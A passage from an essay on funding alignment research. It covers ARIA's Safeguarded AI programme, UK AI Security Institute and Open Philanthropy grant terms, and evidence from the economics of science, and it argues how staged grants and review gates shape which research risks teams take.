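ARIA later dropped a second large call, for applications of the same technology to physical systems such as energy networks. These projects were meant to show a much less risky way of deploying AI than giving the public a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, attributes the decision to progress in AI, which had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". This reason is closer to a failed premise, and the evidence again came from outside the programme.

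Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over from Dalrymple and published a new thesis for it, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It moves the £18 million to open-source tools that let many AI agents write and check mathematical proofs about software and other systems. The original plan was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a gatekeeper like the proof-checking process above. Ammann's second reason for the change is that she now thinks timely international agreement is less likely, so the programme aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

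The new plan assumes that AI agents can greatly speed up this kind of mathematical work without people having to trust them blindly. That is plausible because a small, reliable program can check a proof no matter who wrote it. But people still have to decide whether the specification is right. A proof that a firewall blocks every connection on a list doesn't help if the list is wrong. Ammann acknowledges that how much the agents can help depends on how aligned and reliable they are, and asks whether the programme should assume that frontier models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030". The new plan depends more on other people's alignment research succeeding than the original did, which was meant to be safe even with an AI nobody trusted.

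She lists this as an open question to revisit, without saying what evidence would change the plan. The current funding terms for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, given on a later version of the programme page, are more concrete. ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team of attackers then tests each system. This is much closer to a premise milestone than a written proposal is, especially if the attackers spend the same effort on ordinary software for comparison.

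### How other alignment funders set conditions

The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, ran a true two-stage grant programme in 2024. Its *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) offered up to £200,000 for exploratory or proof-of-concept projects on protecting society and its infrastructure from the risks of AI. One of the main criteria for the first phase's success was whether it identified promising directions for larger grants. The stages therefore served the institute's own learning as much as any team's project, and a negative result could still have shown the institute where not to spend. As of October 2024, it had not published the terms of the second phase, including how a team could enter it.

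The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, whose backers include governments, AI companies and charities, is larger and pays in instalments instead of stages. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets the usual range at £50,000 to £1 million. Applicants begin with a short expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants then spend four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor from the institute, and a panel that doesn't include the sponsor assesses the results. The programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, reports more than £27 million for over 60 projects in the first round, an average of roughly £450,000, and says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

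Funded teams receive their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on their milestones. For a one-year project costing £300,000, the host organisation must cover about £25,000 a month before the institute reimburses it. A university can manage this more easily than a new nonprofit. The institute will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

The AI Security Institute's staged payments don't depend on whether a project's core assumption passes a test. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists the acceptable deliverables as papers, code, simulations, experiments, services and prototypes, all of which a team can produce whether or not its idea works. A team that can't finish faces a formal review and, if it has no valid reason, may lose its funding or have to return part of it. Teams can ask for more money later, but the institute doesn't promise any.

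At the end, the institute checks whether the project has met all the agreed outcomes, so the wording of those outcomes can determine whether a project succeeds. A team that promised to show that debate improves human judgement would miss its outcome if its experiment found no improvement, but the same experiment would succeed if the team had promised to find out whether debate helps. The milestones are in each project's funding agreement rather than the general guidance, so outsiders can't tell from the guidance how many projects promised to answer a question rather than show a particular result.

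The AI Security Institute's smaller Challenge Fund has similar conditions. It awards £50,000 to £200,000 per project and expects teams to report progress against financial and non-financial measures. The AI Safety Fund, which supports research on the risks of advanced AI, considers milestones before making an award. In its cybersecurity call, it judges a proposal's feasibility partly by whether it has a clear timeline with well-defined milestones.

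Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the field's largest funders. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, puts the technical safety team's grants at more than $150 million in 2025. Early that year, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) set aside about $40 million for grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants first had to submit only 300 words. The only condition on payment it mentioned was a set of legal checks, though individual grant agreements may contain others.

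Applicants could still arrange stages for themselves. The call covered grants ranging from quick ones for access to AI models to funding for a new organisation, and the same people could submit several applications. A team could have asked for enough to run one decisive test, then used the result to support a larger application. Open Philanthropy also seemed to be redirecting money in response to evidence. It wanted new ways to find the features inside models, especially methods other than SAEs, and noted that interpretability methods had rarely outperformed methods that ignore a model's internals.

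### Evidence from other fields

Nobody seems to have compared alignment teams on staged grants with similar teams on ordinary ones. The best evidence about small first awards comes from US government grants to small businesses. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), the economist Sabrina Howell studied a Department of Energy programme that gives companies $150,000 for about nine months of proof-of-concept work. Winners can then apply for a further $1 million. Officials rank the applicants in each competition, so Howell compared companies just above the cutoff with those just below it, which should be similar except for the money.

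The small award roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19%. It also increased patenting and revenue. Howell concluded that the money probably helped because companies used it to build and test prototypes, not because investors treated the award as a seal of approval. The $1 million award had much weaker effects, partly because many of the most successful companies had already found private investors and so never applied for it.

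This supports paying for early tests, but the result for the large award probably doesn't carry over to alignment. A company with a working battery prototype can look for investors, while a team that has shown that stable arguments exist for most hard questions has nothing to sell. The small award may therefore be of little use unless a funder is ready with the large one. Howell also measured commercial success, which isn't the same as finding out whether an idea is true.

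ARIA's approach resembles that of ARPA-E, a US agency that funds risky energy research and gives its programme directors a lot of control. *Know When to Fold 'Em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) uses the agency's internal records to describe what directors do after making an award. Directors can change a project's milestones, budget or length, or end it. The study has no comparison group of projects that directors had to leave alone, so it can't show whether their interventions led to better research.

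A funder that lets a team revise its milestones should keep the original ones on file. In a progress report, replacing a measure the team has just failed can look the same as moving a deadline because a machine arrived late.

Evidence from biology suggests that gates can do harm. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding leading life scientists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds people instead of projects, for five years at a time. Its first review is lenient, and scientists who lose their appointment get money to wind down their work. Grants from the National Institutes of Health are usually shorter, pay for a specific project, and are harder to renew after a failure.

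The researchers compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but worked under the usual grants. They gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier careers resembled those of the investigators, then looked at how each group's work changed over time. The Howard Hughes appointment led to 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. The investigators also moved into new topics more often, and published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. The increase in failures supports the explanation that the investigators took more risks, because risk-taking should produce more failures as well as more successes.

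The comparison wasn't randomised. Howard Hughes chooses people it expects to do well and may see promise that isn't visible in their publications. It also gives them more money and prestige, which could explain some of the difference. The scientists had already done outstanding work, so the result is weak evidence about how much freedom to give a new team with an untested idea.

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) isolates the effect of incentives better because participants were randomly assigned to pay contracts. They ran a simulated lemonade stand and could either make small changes to a known strategy or look for a better one. Those whose pay depended only on their results in the later rounds explored more, and were more likely to find a good new strategy, than those on a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay. The threat of early termination reduced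 exploration, but paying people who were terminated partly offset this. Running a simulated lemonade stand is very different from doing research, so the results may not carry over to research grants.

### Why a gate can push teams towards safe work

Suppose a team can choose between a safe project with a 90% chance of passing the review and a bold one with a 30% chance. The bold project would be worth ten times as much to the world if it passed, so a funder should prefer it. But the team is three times as likely to keep its jobs with the safe project, so the bold one is the better choice for the team only if the next grant after a bold success is worth more than three times as much to them.

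Now suppose the funder also makes a payment to teams that fail, worth half as much to them as the ordinary next grant. If that grant is worth 1 and the reward for a bold success is $k$, the team should choose the bold project when

$$0.3k + 0.7 \times 0.5 > 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5$$

which means that $k$ has to be above 2 instead of 3. The payment helps because the bold project fails more often. It doesn't remove the need for a larger reward, since a team that is equally well off after failing and after passing an easy test still has no reason to attempt anything difficult.

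The same pressure affects the choice of measure. A team that knows its SAEs reconstruct activations well but may do worse than a linear probe will prefer a milestone about reconstruction. It can do this honestly, because there is nearly always a respectable argument for the measure on which its method does well. In the example with ten teams, such choices could raise the pass rate for false assumptions from 20% to 60%.

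### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to pay for a clear negative result. The funder could promise each team the rest of its first award, and perhaps a bonus, for showing convincingly that its own premise is false. This would make it easier for a team to choose a hard test. It would also attract people who pick hopeless premises because they are easy to refute, so the funder should approve the premise beforehand and check that somebody was seriously planning to rely on it. The payment should also depend on a working positive control and a large enough sample, so someone has to read the work closely.

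Bridge funding pays a team for a few months after the funder stops its project. ARIA did something similar when it dropped its second large call, letting existing projects run to their planned end and considering extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. In the invented example, giving £100,000 to each of the 5.9 teams that fail would raise the cost per true assumption from £3.4 million to £3.6 million. That is worth paying if it keeps teams from choosing easy tests, which would raise the cost to £5.5 million. A less visible drawback is that researchers spend those months on their old subject when another team might need them. The funder could reduce this by paying them to write up the result and join a different project rather than continue the one that has ended.

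Independent reviewers are less likely to accept a flattering measure, or to continue a project because they chose it. The Alignment Project's selection panel excludes the sponsor who helped to write the proposal for a similar reason, and a funder could use the same rule for further awards. But the field is small, and anyone who understands a debate protocol well enough to judge it has probably worked with the team or competes with it for money. People from neighbouring fields, such as statistics or experimental psychology, could check the design of the test even if they couldn't judge the agenda. Reviews also take time and money. Four experts who each spend two days on a £100,000 project at £1,000 a day add 8% to its cost, and a month's delay to find them may matter more.

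A funder can also commit to researchers for longer than to their project. For example, it could guarantee three researchers their salaries for two years and review their agenda after three months. If the core assumption failed, they would start on something else without looking for new jobs. This keeps the most useful part of the Howard Hughes model without the five-year wait for a review. However, the funder may pay for two years of weak work by people it chose badly, so it would have to be more selective at the start and would probably favour researchers who already have a reputation.
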